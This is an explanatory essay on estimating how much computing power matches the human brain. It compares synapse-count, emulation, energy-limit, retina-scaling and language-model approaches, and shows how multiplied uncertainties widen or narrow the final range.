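A compartment is a piece of a neuron small enough for the voltage to be nearly the same throughout. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10,000 compartments per neuron, about one for each synapse. They chose time steps to suit the fastest process at each level of detail. The evidence they reviewed suggested that differences in spike timing as small as 0.4 to 1.4 milliseconds might matter, so a spiking network needs about 1,000 steps a second. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so modeling them requires 10,000 steps a second.

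Each total should be the number of things to update, times the FLOPs per update, times the steps per second. Carlsmith noticed that the entry for the spiking network doesn't follow this rule. With the table's inputs, 1e15 connections × 10 FLOPs × 1,000 steps is 1e19, ten times the published figure. One FLOP per connection would give 1e18, the same as the upper time-step total above. If the program updated only the 1e11 neurons at every step, at ten FLOPs each, the total would be 1e15. So even for this one level, the estimate varies by four orders of magnitude depending on whether the connections need updating at every step.

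The entry for electrophysiology has a similar problem. Its 1e22 is the product of 1e15 compartments, 1,000 FLOPs and 10,000 steps per second. But the table labels the 1,000 as FLOPs per millisecond, which would make the total 1e21, since a second has only 1,000 milliseconds. The confusion probably comes from the Hodgkin-Huxley neuron model, whose 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond already include ten steps of 0.1 milliseconds each.

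Even 1e21 FLOP/s is well above the 1.4e20 that Kording's ten-micron pieces might take, because Sandberg and Bostrom assume nearly nine times as many pieces per neuron. They called their figures order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable". They wanted to estimate when computers would be powerful enough, and by their reckoning an extra order of magnitude would add only about five years.

The estimates diverge even more at the finest levels of detail. In 2018 Henry Markram, who led a large European brain-simulation project, estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would take about 4e29 FLOP/s. This is close to the entry for the distribution of protein complexes, but more than thirteen orders of magnitude below the 1e43 entry for single molecules. Most of the difference between the two entries comes from the time step, since following single molecules takes 1e15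 steps a second instead of a million.

### Which level did the experts favour?

Sandberg and Bostrom based their roadmap partly on a two-day workshop in Oxford in 2007. In an informal poll there, most participants expected an emulation to need a level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome, which would take 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two were more optimistic about simpler models. Another two thought that the first emulations might need to include the states or distribution of protein complexes, which would take 1e27 to 1e30 FLOP/s, but that later versions could mostly run at the level of spiking networks or electrophysiology.

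The poll is weak evidence. The roadmap thanks only 13 participants by name, among them Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had already published their own brain estimates. Carlsmith notes that strong selection effects probably determined who attended. The participants were also estimating the requirements for reproducing a particular person's brain. Fiala thought that capturing what makes an individual brain distinctive would require at least a spiking network, and capturing the full contribution of ion channels, internal chemistry and random synapses would probably require something closer to the metabolome.

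*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) turned this disagreement into a probability distribution by running 100,000 scenarios with randomly chosen inputs. In each scenario, the model drew a required level of detail, centered on detailed electrophysiology with a variance of one level, and looked up the processing power that level needed. It also drew a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a future course for computer prices, and dates by which scanning and neuroscience would be ready.

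An uncertainty of one level on this ladder covers several orders of magnitude. If the draws follow a bell curve centred on electrophysiology, about two-thirds of them fall within one level of it, between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s.

In the scenarios that succeeded, half of the emulations arrived before 2064, and the middle half arrived between 2053 and 2080. In about 20% of all scenarios, computers never became powerful enough. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices but kept the same assumptions about the brain, that share rose to 51%. He describes the model as mostly a combination of his own guesses and says it is useful because it makes them explicit.

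The units in Sandberg's paper also need checking. He concludes that an emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 1e27 MIPS, which he describes as roughly the proteome level. One MIPS is a million instructions per second, so the threshold is 1e33 instructions per second. The 2008 ladder puts the proteome level at 1e26 FLOP/s. The difference between an instruction and a FLOP can't plausibly explain a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

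Recent work has not settled which level of detail is right. Zanichelli and colleagues describe simulations on large clusters of graphics chips that approach the scale of a human brain, though with simplified neurons. A single chip can now simulate an insect's entire nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues propose finding out which details a model can leave out by starting with worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, and collecting complete structural, functional and molecular data from the same animals.

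### Why emulation figures tell us little about tasks

A working emulation could do whatever the original brain could do. So if electrophysiology turned out to be the right level of detail for emulation, 1e22 FLOP/s would also be enough to match the brain's performance on tasks. But the minimum needed to match that performance could be many orders of magnitude lower.

Emulation takes a lot of computing power partly because it substitutes detail for understanding. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that an emulator needs a full inventory of the brain's parts and rules for how each part changes, but not an explanation of why a piece of cortex is structured as it is. A team that doesn't know what a detail is for has to keep it in case it matters. Sandberg and Bostrom also wanted to predict the first emulation, and expected later ones to need less detail once researchers had working models to experiment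 on.

Computer chips show how large the excess can be. The V100 graphics processor has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick would give 2e19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times the chip's actual performance. Carlsmith also describes a transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502, the 1970s microprocessor from Jonas and Kording's experiment. The original chip ran at about a million ticks a second. The simulation ran at about a thousand, on a computer that ran at about a billion, so it was roughly a million times less efficient than the chip.

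Carlsmith admits that he couldn't have corrected the V100 estimate without knowing how the chip works. He adds that a modeller who doesn't understand the system could also choose a level of detail that is too coarse and get a figure that is too low.

Sandberg and Bostrom explain that a model can safely ignore small details when the system has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour is insensitive to what happens at much smaller scales. For example, a programmer can predict what a computer will calculate from its bits, without following the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent water lacks this separation because small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain were like turbulence at every scale, no level of simulation would count as an emulation.

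They cite one result that points towards turbulence, in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. This is more of a problem for emulation than for task matching, because a system that matches the brain's performance has to make equally good decisions, but not the same decision in every borderline case. Real brains are noisy enough that they wouldn't always repeat their own decisions in such cases.

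### Multiplying one allowance by another

An estimate can also become very large even when no single assumption looks extreme. In 2005, Kurzweil gave 1e19 calculations per second as an upper bound for simulating a person's mind. He assumed that each of 1e14 connections could act every five milliseconds, which makes about 1e16 synaptic transactions a second. He then allowed a generous 1,000 calculations per transaction to cover interactions in the dendrites. With Carlsmith's firing rates, the same method would give only 1e16 to 1e17 calculations per second.

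One estimate from 2015 that Carlsmith lists is about a hundred times higher, at 1.075e21 FLOP/s. It allows for computation in dendrites and for other processes inside neurons. The figure is equal to the following product:

86 billion neurons × 25,000 synapses × 200 spikes per second × 2,500 operations = 1.075e21

The first two numbers imply about 2e15 synapses, twice the top of the usual range. The firing rate is 200 times Carlsmith's highest. Multiplying the synapse count by the firing rate gives 4.3e17 synaptic events per second, 430 times the top of the baseline, before any allowance for what happens inside the neuron. Applying the same allowance of 2,500 operations to Carlsmith's baseline lowers the total to between 2.5e16 and 2.5e18. Most of the gap between this estimate and his range therefore comes from the synapse count and the firing rate, which researchers have at least tried to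 measure, rather than from newly discovered processes in the dendrites.

Multiplying allowances is reasonable when each one covers something different and is a best guess. When every factor is a cautious upper limit, the product can be far too high. A tenfold error in any one factor would be unremarkable in this field, but four factors that are each ten times too high make the answer 10,000 times too high.

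Published reports of some very high estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In 2006, Tuszynski estimated how much computing might happen in microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Sandberg and Bostrom list his figure as 1e28 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith lists it as 1e21. For Thagard's 2002 estimate, which counts proteins, Sandberg and Bostrom list 1e23 and Carlsmith lists 1e21.

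### What 20 watts can pay for

A computer erases information when different starting points lead to the same result. If it adds 58 and 23 and keeps only the answer, 81, nobody can work out which two numbers it added. Erasure leaves the computer with fewer possible states, which lowers its entropy (roughly, the number of ways to arrange its microscopic parts). Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of the computer and its surroundings can't fall, so the computer has to release heat.

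Landauer's principle sets the minimum energy for each erased bit at k × T × ln 2. Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, which relates temperature to energy. T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. For a human brain, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The brain's temperature is about 310 kelvin. The temperature of the air outside doesn't help, because the brain gets rid of its heat through the blood and skull.
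2. The minimum energy is 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.69, or about 3e-21 joules per bit.
3. The brain uses at most about 20 joules a second, which is 20 watts.
4. Dividing 20 by 3e-21 gives about 7e21 erased bits per second.

In a 2016 paper that Carlsmith cites, Sandberg calculated a limit of 1.6e22, more than twice as high. He also assumed 20 watts and body temperature, but used a minimum energy of 1.3e-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that value with the base-ten logarithm of 2 (0.30) instead of the natural logarithm (0.69), which probably explains the difference. The correct limit is about 7e21.

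The limit is higher than it needs to be, because it includes a lot of energy that the brain doesn't use for computing. By rough estimates, housekeeping such as making proteins and fats uses about 40% of the brain's energy, and about 25% of the energy used in the cortex's grey matter. Spikes, which mainly carry information from place to place, use about another 17% in grey matter. Leaving out these uses would lower the limit by less than a factor of ten.

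### From erased bits to FLOPs

If the brain worked by performing ordinary FLOPs, each one would turn two numbers into one of the same length, and so erase at least as many bits as one number contains. With 8-bit numbers, 7e21 erasures per second would allow at most about 9e20 FLOP/s. Real multiplier circuits also erase bits in their intermediate steps. The most efficient design Carlsmith found erases 512 bits for each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to about 1e19 FLOP/s.

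But the brain may work in a quite different way. Carlsmith uses his bridge analogy again to explain the problem. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and you learn that the builders of the old bridge used no more than 100,000 pounds. Then 100,000 bricks are enough if the bridge is made of brick, but if it is made of steel, you can infer very little from the mortar about how many bricks you will need.

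Some calculations need many operations but, in principle, no erasures. One is splitting the product of two primes into its factors. Each product has only one such pair, so the answer preserves all the information in the question. A computer can also make multiplication reversible by keeping one of the two input numbers along with the result. In theory, any calculation can avoid nearly all erasures in this way, with a manageable increase in time and memory, although some researchers still dispute this. A brain that computed reversibly could do far more than 7e21 operations a second on its 20 watts.

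Carlsmith needs two further claims to convert erasures to FLOPs. The first is that a basic useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and the second is that one FLOP is enough to capture what matters about that operation. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both seemed to expect this. Kaplan argued that computing systems rarely do much with a bit before erasing it. Riedel pointed out that perception has to discard information. For example, the brain reduces the effects of trillions of photons to a choice between left and right when it decides which way to dodge a flying rock.

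Paul Christiano was less sure that erasure is the natural way to compute. He thought brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had access to useful ones. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, also thought some nearly reversible processes might play a part in the brain's computing.

Carlsmith finds the physical evidence more convincing than the arguments about algorithms. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts waste almost none, and the brain's known parts waste a great deal. Physicists measure this waste in kT (Boltzmann's constant times temperature), and Landauer's minimum is 0.69 kT. One spike in the cortex uses 1e10 to 1e11 kT. A 1998 study estimated that synapses and cells use between 1e5 and 1e8 kT for each bit they register. The brain is also warm and noisy, and relies on chemicals that spread by diffusion, which can't be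 reversed without using energy.

Christiano derived another limit from how fast the brain uses its fuel, ATP. Each molecule releases about 25 kT of energy, and he was very confident that the brain needs at least ten molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2e20 molecules a second, so by his estimate 2e19 FLOP/s would be enough to match it.

These arguments persuaded Carlsmith that the brain's tasks are very unlikely to need more than 7e21 FLOP/s, and he suspects that 1e20 would be more than enough. But he doesn't consider the limit certain. The strongest evidence is about how much energy the brain's parts waste, which doesn't depend on the minimum set by Landauer's principle. The physicist David Wolpert told him that applying the principle rigorously to the brain would take a large research project.

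The limit also doesn't apply to emulation, so the ladder's entries above 7e21, which are most of them, aren't necessarily wrong. The computer running an emulation has its own power supply, and may need far more operations to simulate a process than the process itself could perform. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, the first emulations used much more power than a living brain, and in some they used more than the world's entire electricity production.

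### How efficient is the brain?

In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computing and 3.5 watts for communication (sending spikes and releasing neurotransmitters). If only the 0.1 watts went to erasing bits, Landauer's principle would limit the cortex to about 3e19 erasures a second. The split between computing and communication depends on what counts as computing, since a synapse both delivers a signal and changes its strength. Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron's computing falls short of the best possible efficiency by a factor of about 1e8.

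In a 2022 essay, Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and the brain, argued instead that the brain runs close to the physical limits for a conventional computer, one that erases bits as it works. His energy limits are much higher than Landauer's minimum because they include the energy needed to make each operation reliable and to move bits from place to place. Critics disputed his figure for moving bits, arguing that real connections can use less energy over the same distance than his minimum. The disagreement is partly about which limit to compare the brain with, and partly about whether Cannell's limit is a law of physics or a property of certain kinds of wire.

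Any such comparison also depends on how much computing the brain does, which is the number in dispute. If the brain does the equivalent of 1e13 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it uses about 7e8 times Landauer's minimum (the least energy needed to erase one bit) per FLOP, which makes it roughly as efficient as a V100. At 1e15 FLOP/s it uses 7e6 times the minimum, and at 1e17 it uses 7e4 times. At 1e21 it would use only seven times the minimum. Anyone who defends an estimate that high for task matching has to explain how brain cells come so close to the limit when a single spike uses at least ten billion times as much energy as erasing one bit.

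## Reasons the estimate may be too high

Nearly every allowance so far adds to a starting figure of 1 FLOP per synaptic event, but the brain's tasks may need less than that. Carlsmith found the arguments for smaller figures more convincing than the arguments for larger ones. He admitted that the comparison is uneven, because it is generally easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than to show that less would not be enough.

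### Many neurons, few variables

The neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons to represent the same variable, probably because single neurons are too noisy to do it reliably. Digital chips have no such noise, so a program could store the variable as one number.

Researchers look for this redundancy by measuring the dimensionality of brain activity. A recording of 1,000 neurons gives 1,000 numbers at each moment. If those neurons always rise and fall together in ten fixed patterns, their activity has ten dimensions. Ten numbers, one for the strength of each pattern, are then enough to describe it. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar that gives about ten dimensions for local networks of thousands of neurons. He says that with more time, he would have investigated this subject first.

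The patterns of activity that neurons produce seem to reflect how the neurons are wired. *Perturbing low dimensional activity manifolds in spiking neuronal networks* (Wärnberg and Kumar, 2019) discusses an experiment in which monkeys learned to control a computer with their brain activity. The monkeys learned quickly when the task used patterns their neurons already produced, and slowly or not at all when it required new ones. In the paper's simulations, new patterns required much larger changes to the synapses.

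To estimate roughly how much computing this could save, suppose the brain consists of 2e7 local networks of 5,000 neurons each. A program replaces each network with ten variables and recalculates every variable from all ten once a millisecond. Each network then takes 100 multiplications and 100 additions per step, or 4e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is less than half the low end of the baseline. But the computation grows with the square of the number of variables, so 100 variables per network would take 4e14 FLOP/s, and 500 would take 1e16, ten times the high end of the baseline. With 500 variables, the program would need more computing than simulating the synapses it replaces, unless most of the variables change slowly or don't affect each other.

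So it matters whether the true number is nearer ten or 500, and newer recordings often find more than ten.

Studies still find few dimensions when animals do simple tasks. In monkeys, *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* found two to four dimensions during any one task and about five to eight across all tasks. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) argues that such low counts often reflect simple laboratory tasks, and that recording more neurons won't raise them unless the task also becomes more complex.

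Results from mice fit this argument. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* describes recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The neurons' activity had about 30 dimensions when the mice saw 32 images and about 1,000 when they saw 2,800.

Two large studies of mice disagree about whether the dimensionality of neural activity keeps growing as researchers record more neurons. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, found that it levels off by a few thousand neurons. They describe the dimensionality as low for the number of cells, but still at least in the hundreds. Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, recorded a million neurons and found that dimensionality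 kept growing.

Much of this disagreement may come from how they count. Dahmen's team used the participation ratio, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the separate patterns. Ten equally strong patterns give a ratio of 10. But if one pattern accounts for 90% of the variance and 90 weak ones share the rest, the ratio is only about 1.2. Dahmen's team notes that measures that count every significant pattern, however weak, may behave differently, and cites the work of Manley's team as an example.

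It is unclear whether the weak patterns matter for the brain's tasks. Manley and colleagues found that 16 dimensions related to behaviour accounted for half of the variance. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, more than 90% of the dimensions had no connection to the animals' spontaneous movements or to what they sensed. The team could distinguish these signals from noise but didn't know what they were for. Its guesses include hunger and motivation.

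*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) analysed brain scans of volunteers who each looked at about 10,000 photographs. The variance fell steadily across nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, with no point beyond which the remaining dimensions carried no information about the images. A program that kept only the strongest few dimensions would lose some of the information about what the person saw.

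Even if the number of dimensions is low, the computation could still be large. A chess position needs only 64 squares to describe, but choosing a good move can take a great deal of computation. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (2026) shows that randomly wired networks can reproduce the dimensionality of recordings from monkeys' motor cortex, so dimensionality alone can't identify the right model. Redundancy is still a good reason to extend the range downwards, but ten dimensions is too low a figure to apply to the whole brain.

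### Living without a cerebellum

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about 69 billion neurons, or 80% of the brain's total. A very small number of people are born without one, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected or unaffected. Some researchers dispute those reports, and some people without a cerebellum have severe cognitive impairments or trouble controlling their movements.

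Leaving out the cerebellum would hardly change a computing budget based on synapses, so this evidence does not justify cutting the estimate by 80%. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass and less than 10% of its energy use. About 50 billion of its neurons are granule cells, which have few synapses each. Even if each had 100, they would have 5e12 altogether, or 5% of the low estimate of synapses in the whole brain. Leaving out the cerebellum would cut a budget for firing decisions, which counts neurons, about fivefold.

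Carlsmith's main objection is that his estimate is for doing everything a brain can do. Someone without a cerebellum may reason and talk well, but neurosurgery or calligraphy might be beyond them. He makes the same point about people missing other parts of the brain. In a 2004 study of patients who had one hemisphere removed or disconnected to stop severe seizures, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of 53 cases. This shows that some tasks don't need the whole brain, but it doesn't show that the brain has large parts it never needs. Evolution would be unlikely to keep such parts, given how much energy they use.

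### Counting transistors

Counting a system's parts can greatly overestimate its computing power. For example, counting one FLOP per transistor per clock tick overestimates the V100 chip's performance by a factor of 200,000, because each FLOP takes many transistors, and many other transistors store data, move it around or control other circuits.

The transistor-by-transistor simulation of the 6502 processor may have been even less efficient than Carlsmith's report suggests. The report's factor of a million compares only clock speeds, and a modern computer also does more in each tick. The account he quotes calls the host machine "perhaps two million times faster" than the 6502, which would make the simulation about two billion times less efficient than the chip itself.

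If the brain also needed 200,000 synapses for each useful operation, the 1e15 synaptic events at the top of the baseline would amount to only 5e9 FLOP/s. But there is no good reason to apply that ratio to the brain, because a synapse is made of ion channels and proteins and may correspond to a whole circuit on a chip rather than to one transistor. The analogy shows that counting parts can give a figure several orders of magnitude too high, but not whether counting synapses does.

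The same chip shows how a count can come out too low. The V100 has 640 units called tensor cores, each of which can do 128 FLOPs per tick. Someone who identified the cores but assumed each did one operation per tick would get about 6e11 FLOP/s, which is more than a hundred times too low. If a neuron is more like a tensor core than a transistor, as some research on dendrites suggests, one FLOP per synaptic event could be an underestimate for the same reason.

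Engineers are also free of many constraints that shaped the brain. A brain has to grow from a single cell, fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its parts are slow and unreliable, and evolution could only modify existing designs. The human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, far too little to specify 1e14 synapses one by one. Carlsmith thinks that if we understood the brain's overall organisation, much of what it does might turn out to be fairly easy for computers without these constraints.

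### Byrnes's case for 1e14

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a lower figure. He gives a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer of January 2023 could run a system as capable as John von Neumann, after programmers had spent a few years making the system efficient.

Byrnes treats the brain's own computation as an upper bound on the computing power needed to match it, because engineers can use methods that neurons can't. He narrows the count of synaptic events to between 1e13 and 1e14 a second and calls 1e14 FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound". NVIDIA's RTX 4090, the graphics card he has in mind, performs about 8.3e13 FLOP/s.

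He suspects that the right number is less than one FLOP per synaptic event. For example, he imagines a dendrite with clusters of ten synapses, where a cluster has an effect only if all ten receive a spike at once. Instead of adding up ten weights, a program could check whether all ten spikes had arrived, or give each combination of active neurons a serial number and look it up in a table. Real dendrites are more complicated, and neuroscientists disagree about which complications matter.

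One reply to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* accepts 1e14 synaptic events a second as the better middle estimate, but objects that a graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large matrices with few zeros. Spikes are rare and scattered, so a program that follows them spends much of its time fetching data. An RTX 4090 can read about 1e12 bytes a second from its memory. If each synaptic event required one byte, reading alone would occupy about 100 cards. Each card also has only 24 gigabytes (2.4e10 bytes) of memory, while the synapses would take up at least 1e14 bytes.

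These objections are strong against running a copy of the brain's wiring on one gaming computer, but weaker against Byrnes's actual proposal, because he doesn't expect the program to have one virtual synapse for each real one. The disagreement is about whether someone will find a much more compact method. His figure of 1e14 FLOP/s is less controversial than his claim about the gaming computer, because it is well inside Carlsmith's range.

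### Scaling up from the retina

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up from there, which avoids having to choose a level of detail. The retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, is a popular choice because researchers understand it relatively well. About a million ganglion cells carry its output to the brain.

Moravec, who built vision systems for robots, assumed that the retina mainly detects edges and motion. In his experience each detection took a robot about 100 calculations, and he allowed ten detections a second for each ganglion cell:

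1e6 ganglion cells × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second

Moravec took the brain to be about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina, rounded this to 100,000, and got 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain. This ratio depends on the retina's weight, which is uncertain. Moravec used 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar's figure is 0.4 grams, which would lower the estimate to about 4e12 calculations per second.

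Moravec's estimate also leaves out much of what the retina does. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to different light levels, signals when an expected flash fails to appear and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Newer models try to capture its full output by predicting the spikes of its ganglion cells. Carlsmith uses two of them, a convolutional network that Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained on salamander cells in 2019 and a recurrent network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells in 2017. He scales all three estimates by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, which give factors between 1,000 and a million:

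| Model of the retina | FLOP/s for the retina | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's edge and motion detectors | 1e9 | 1e12 to 1e15 |
| Convolutional network | 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e19 |
| Recurrent network | 1e14 | 1e17 to 1e20 |

Estimates based on the two networks exceed Carlsmith's main range, but he considers them only weak evidence for higher requirements. One problem is that the estimates depend on how many cells are assumed to share a network. The convolutional network takes about 2e10 FLOP/s however few cells it predicts, since most of the computation is in its early layers. Carlsmith assumes that 2,500 cells share it, which gives about 1e7 FLOP/s per cell. With the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the estimate for the whole retina would be more than 1e15 FLOP/s, over 100 times the estimate with 2,500 cells, even though the biology is the same.

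The networks may also do more arithmetic than the retina's job requires. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 can label ten pictures a second with 1e10 FLOP/s, half of what the convolutional network uses, although the classifier's pictures contain about 60 times as many numbers. The classifier probably does some of what the retina does, such as detecting edges, and then also recognises the object. As with the artificial networks that imitate a single rat neuron, the size of the network is a poor guide to how much computation the job requires.

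Moravec thought the retina could do more computing per cell than the rest of the brain, because vision is so important that evolution may have packed computation unusually densely into it. But the rest of the brain may do more per cell, since the retina learns less, has fewer connections and sends fewer signals back to earlier stages.

### Image recognition and the visual cortex

The visual cortex is closer to the rest of the brain in structure, but nobody knows everything it does. Image classifiers can do part of it. By 2020 they could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people, and some of their internal units respond to edges and curves, much as neurons in the visual cortex do. In a 2019 study of monkeys, a model based on such a classifier accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the activity of V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

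Carlsmith starts with EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that uses 1e10 FLOP/s. He then estimates what share of the brain's capacity goes to classifying images, and how much larger the network would have to be to match people fully, since classifiers make mistakes that people don't and cover far fewer categories. He calls his values for both "very made-up".

| Estimate | Share of the brain | Increase in network size | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
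|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1% to 1% (a tenth of the visual cortex) | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 0.01% to 0.1% (a hundredth of the visual cortex) | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.003% to 0.03% (a hundredth of V1) | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The share may not be a meaningful number, because V1 does more than classify images. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements. Carlsmith compares estimating the share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The choice of task also matters, because a network that also locates each object in the picture needs about 300 times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2.

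He still takes the results as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low. For the estimate to be well above 1e17 FLOP/s, matching 1% of V1 would have to take about a thousand times as many FLOPs as EfficientNet-B2 uses.

Estimates from other tasks are lower still. Drexler compared a speech-recognition system that used 1e9 FLOP/s with at least 0.1% of the brain, which gives at most 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He got 1e13 from translation, and Kurzweil got 1e14 from a program that locates sounds. Carlsmith didn't check these figures, and each depends on a guess about how much of the brain the task uses.

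### What current AI models use

Large language models do a far wider range of tasks than an image classifier, so they make a better comparison. They read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model uses each of its active parameters once, in one multiplication and one addition. It therefore needs about two FLOPs per active parameter. A model with 1e11 active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second uses:

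2 × 1e11 parameters × 50 tokens per second = 1e13 FLOP/s

Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025 for anyone to download, has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. At 50 tokens a second, it needs about 3.2e12 FLOP/s, a third of the low end of Carlsmith's range. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, also has a trillion parameters. Even if it used all of them for every token, it would need only 1e14 FLOP/s at the same speed. These figures leave out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer.

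Fifty tokens a second is more than ten times as fast as people speak. At speaking speed, Kimi K2 would use about 2e11 FLOP/s. But current models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the faster rate is probably the fairer comparison.

A model can use nearly as many FLOP/s as the low end of the brain estimate while storing far less, because it uses each active parameter more often than the brain is assumed to use each synapse. Kimi K2 has 100 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than the brain has synapses, but it uses each active parameter 50 times a second. In the baseline, each synapse receives a spike at most once a second.

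The best models now match or exceed experts on some tasks. But their developers rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing power the models use to perform those tasks.

Brains also do things that these models don't. People keep learning on the job for years, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, even when it uses new information in the text it is given. Neurosurgery and calligraphy also require controlling a body, which a model that only reads and writes text doesn't do.

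Because of these gaps, current models don't yet meet Carlsmith's standard of doing every task a brain can do, so the computing power they use isn't an upper bound on what the brain's full range of abilities requires. It is good evidence about the tasks they can already do. If a model like Kimi K2 does the work of 10% of the brain, scaling up to the whole brain gives 3e13 FLOP/s, and if it does the work of 1%, 3e14 FLOP/s. Both are below Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, which would be enough to run about 300 copies of Kimi K2 at once.

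The gaps also don't show that matching people takes many more FLOP/s. Three of Carlsmith's experts favoured an estimate that a model's computation would only about double if it kept learning by gradient descent as it ran. A model may also fail at a task because it didn't learn the right skill in training, and more computing while it runs won't necessarily fix that.

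## Combining the parts: why a wide range in both directions can be reasonable

Dendrites, ion channels and finer time steps raise the estimate, while redundancy among neurons and the efficiency of current AI models lower it. A single answer has to combine all of these with the basic count. Much of the width of the resulting range comes from ignorance about the brain, but some comes from how the factors are combined, which can add or remove several orders of magnitude.

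### Why the errors multiply

The basic estimate is a product, so a mistake in any factor multiplies the answer. If someone overestimates both the number of synapses and the firing rate by a factor of three, the estimate is nine times too high. Statisticians handle this with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On a base-ten scale, 1e14 becomes 14 and 1e15 becomes 15, so an order of magnitude is one unit.

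The usual plus-or-minus notation doesn't work for such wide ranges. "1e15 plus or minus 1e17" would include negative amounts of computing power, while "1e15, within a factor of 100 either way" makes sense. The midpoint also depends on the scale. The ordinary midpoint between 1e13 and 1e17 is 5e16, which is only a factor of two below the top, but the midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1e15.

The range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s that Carlsmith finds plausible comes from three factors, whose sources the section on the basic count describes:

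| Factor | Low | High | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e15 | 1 |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per synaptic event | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Product | 1e13 | 1e17 | 4 |

The product spans four orders of magnitude only because the bottom row multiplies all three low values together, and then all three high values. If the errors are independent, they will usually partly cancel. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with the remaining 10% split evenly above and below. The chance that all three true values lie above their ranges is then 5% × 5% × 5%, or 1 in 8,000.

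For independent errors that follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the squares of the widths add up:

1. Measured from the midpoint, the three ranges extend 0.5, 0.5 and 1 order in each direction.
2. Their squares are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, which add up to 1.5.
3. The square root of 1.5 is about 1.22, so the combined range extends 1.22 orders each way from 1e15.
4. The result is a range of about 6e13 to 1.7e16 FLOP/s, or 2.4 orders in total.

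This combined range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, as does each of the three input ranges. The 90% is an assumption for this example, since Carlsmith gave no probabilities for his ranges.

The factor with the widest range accounts for most of the width of the combined range. Even if researchers measured the number of synapses and the firing rate perfectly, the combined range would shrink only from 2.4 orders of magnitude to 2.

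### Errors that move together

The figure of 2.4 orders of magnitude is correct only if the errors are independent. The number of synapses and the firing rate probably aren't independent, because the same energy supply limits both. A high value for one makes a low value for the other more likely, which narrows the range a little.

Modelling allowances are more likely to err in the same direction. Carlsmith suggests that if synapses do sophisticated computing that a program can't simplify, dendrites probably do too.

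How a modeller divides up the problem also affects the width of the range, and a long list of separate factors can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose someone splits the hundredfold range for FLOPs per event into two tenfold ranges, one for signalling and one for a learning factor that multiplies it. If the modeller treats these as independent, the combined range for the whole brain shrinks from 2.4 orders of magnitude to 2 without any new evidence. If the two errors always move together, the range stays at 2.4 orders.

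Sandberg's forecast of brain emulation, which draws its inputs at random, has a similar weakness. It treats future gains in computing power and energy efficiency as unrelated, although he expects large gains in one to usually accompany large gains in the other.

### Doubt about the model itself

So far the calculation assumes that counting synaptic events is the right method. A forecaster who isn't sure of this can weight several models and combine their results.

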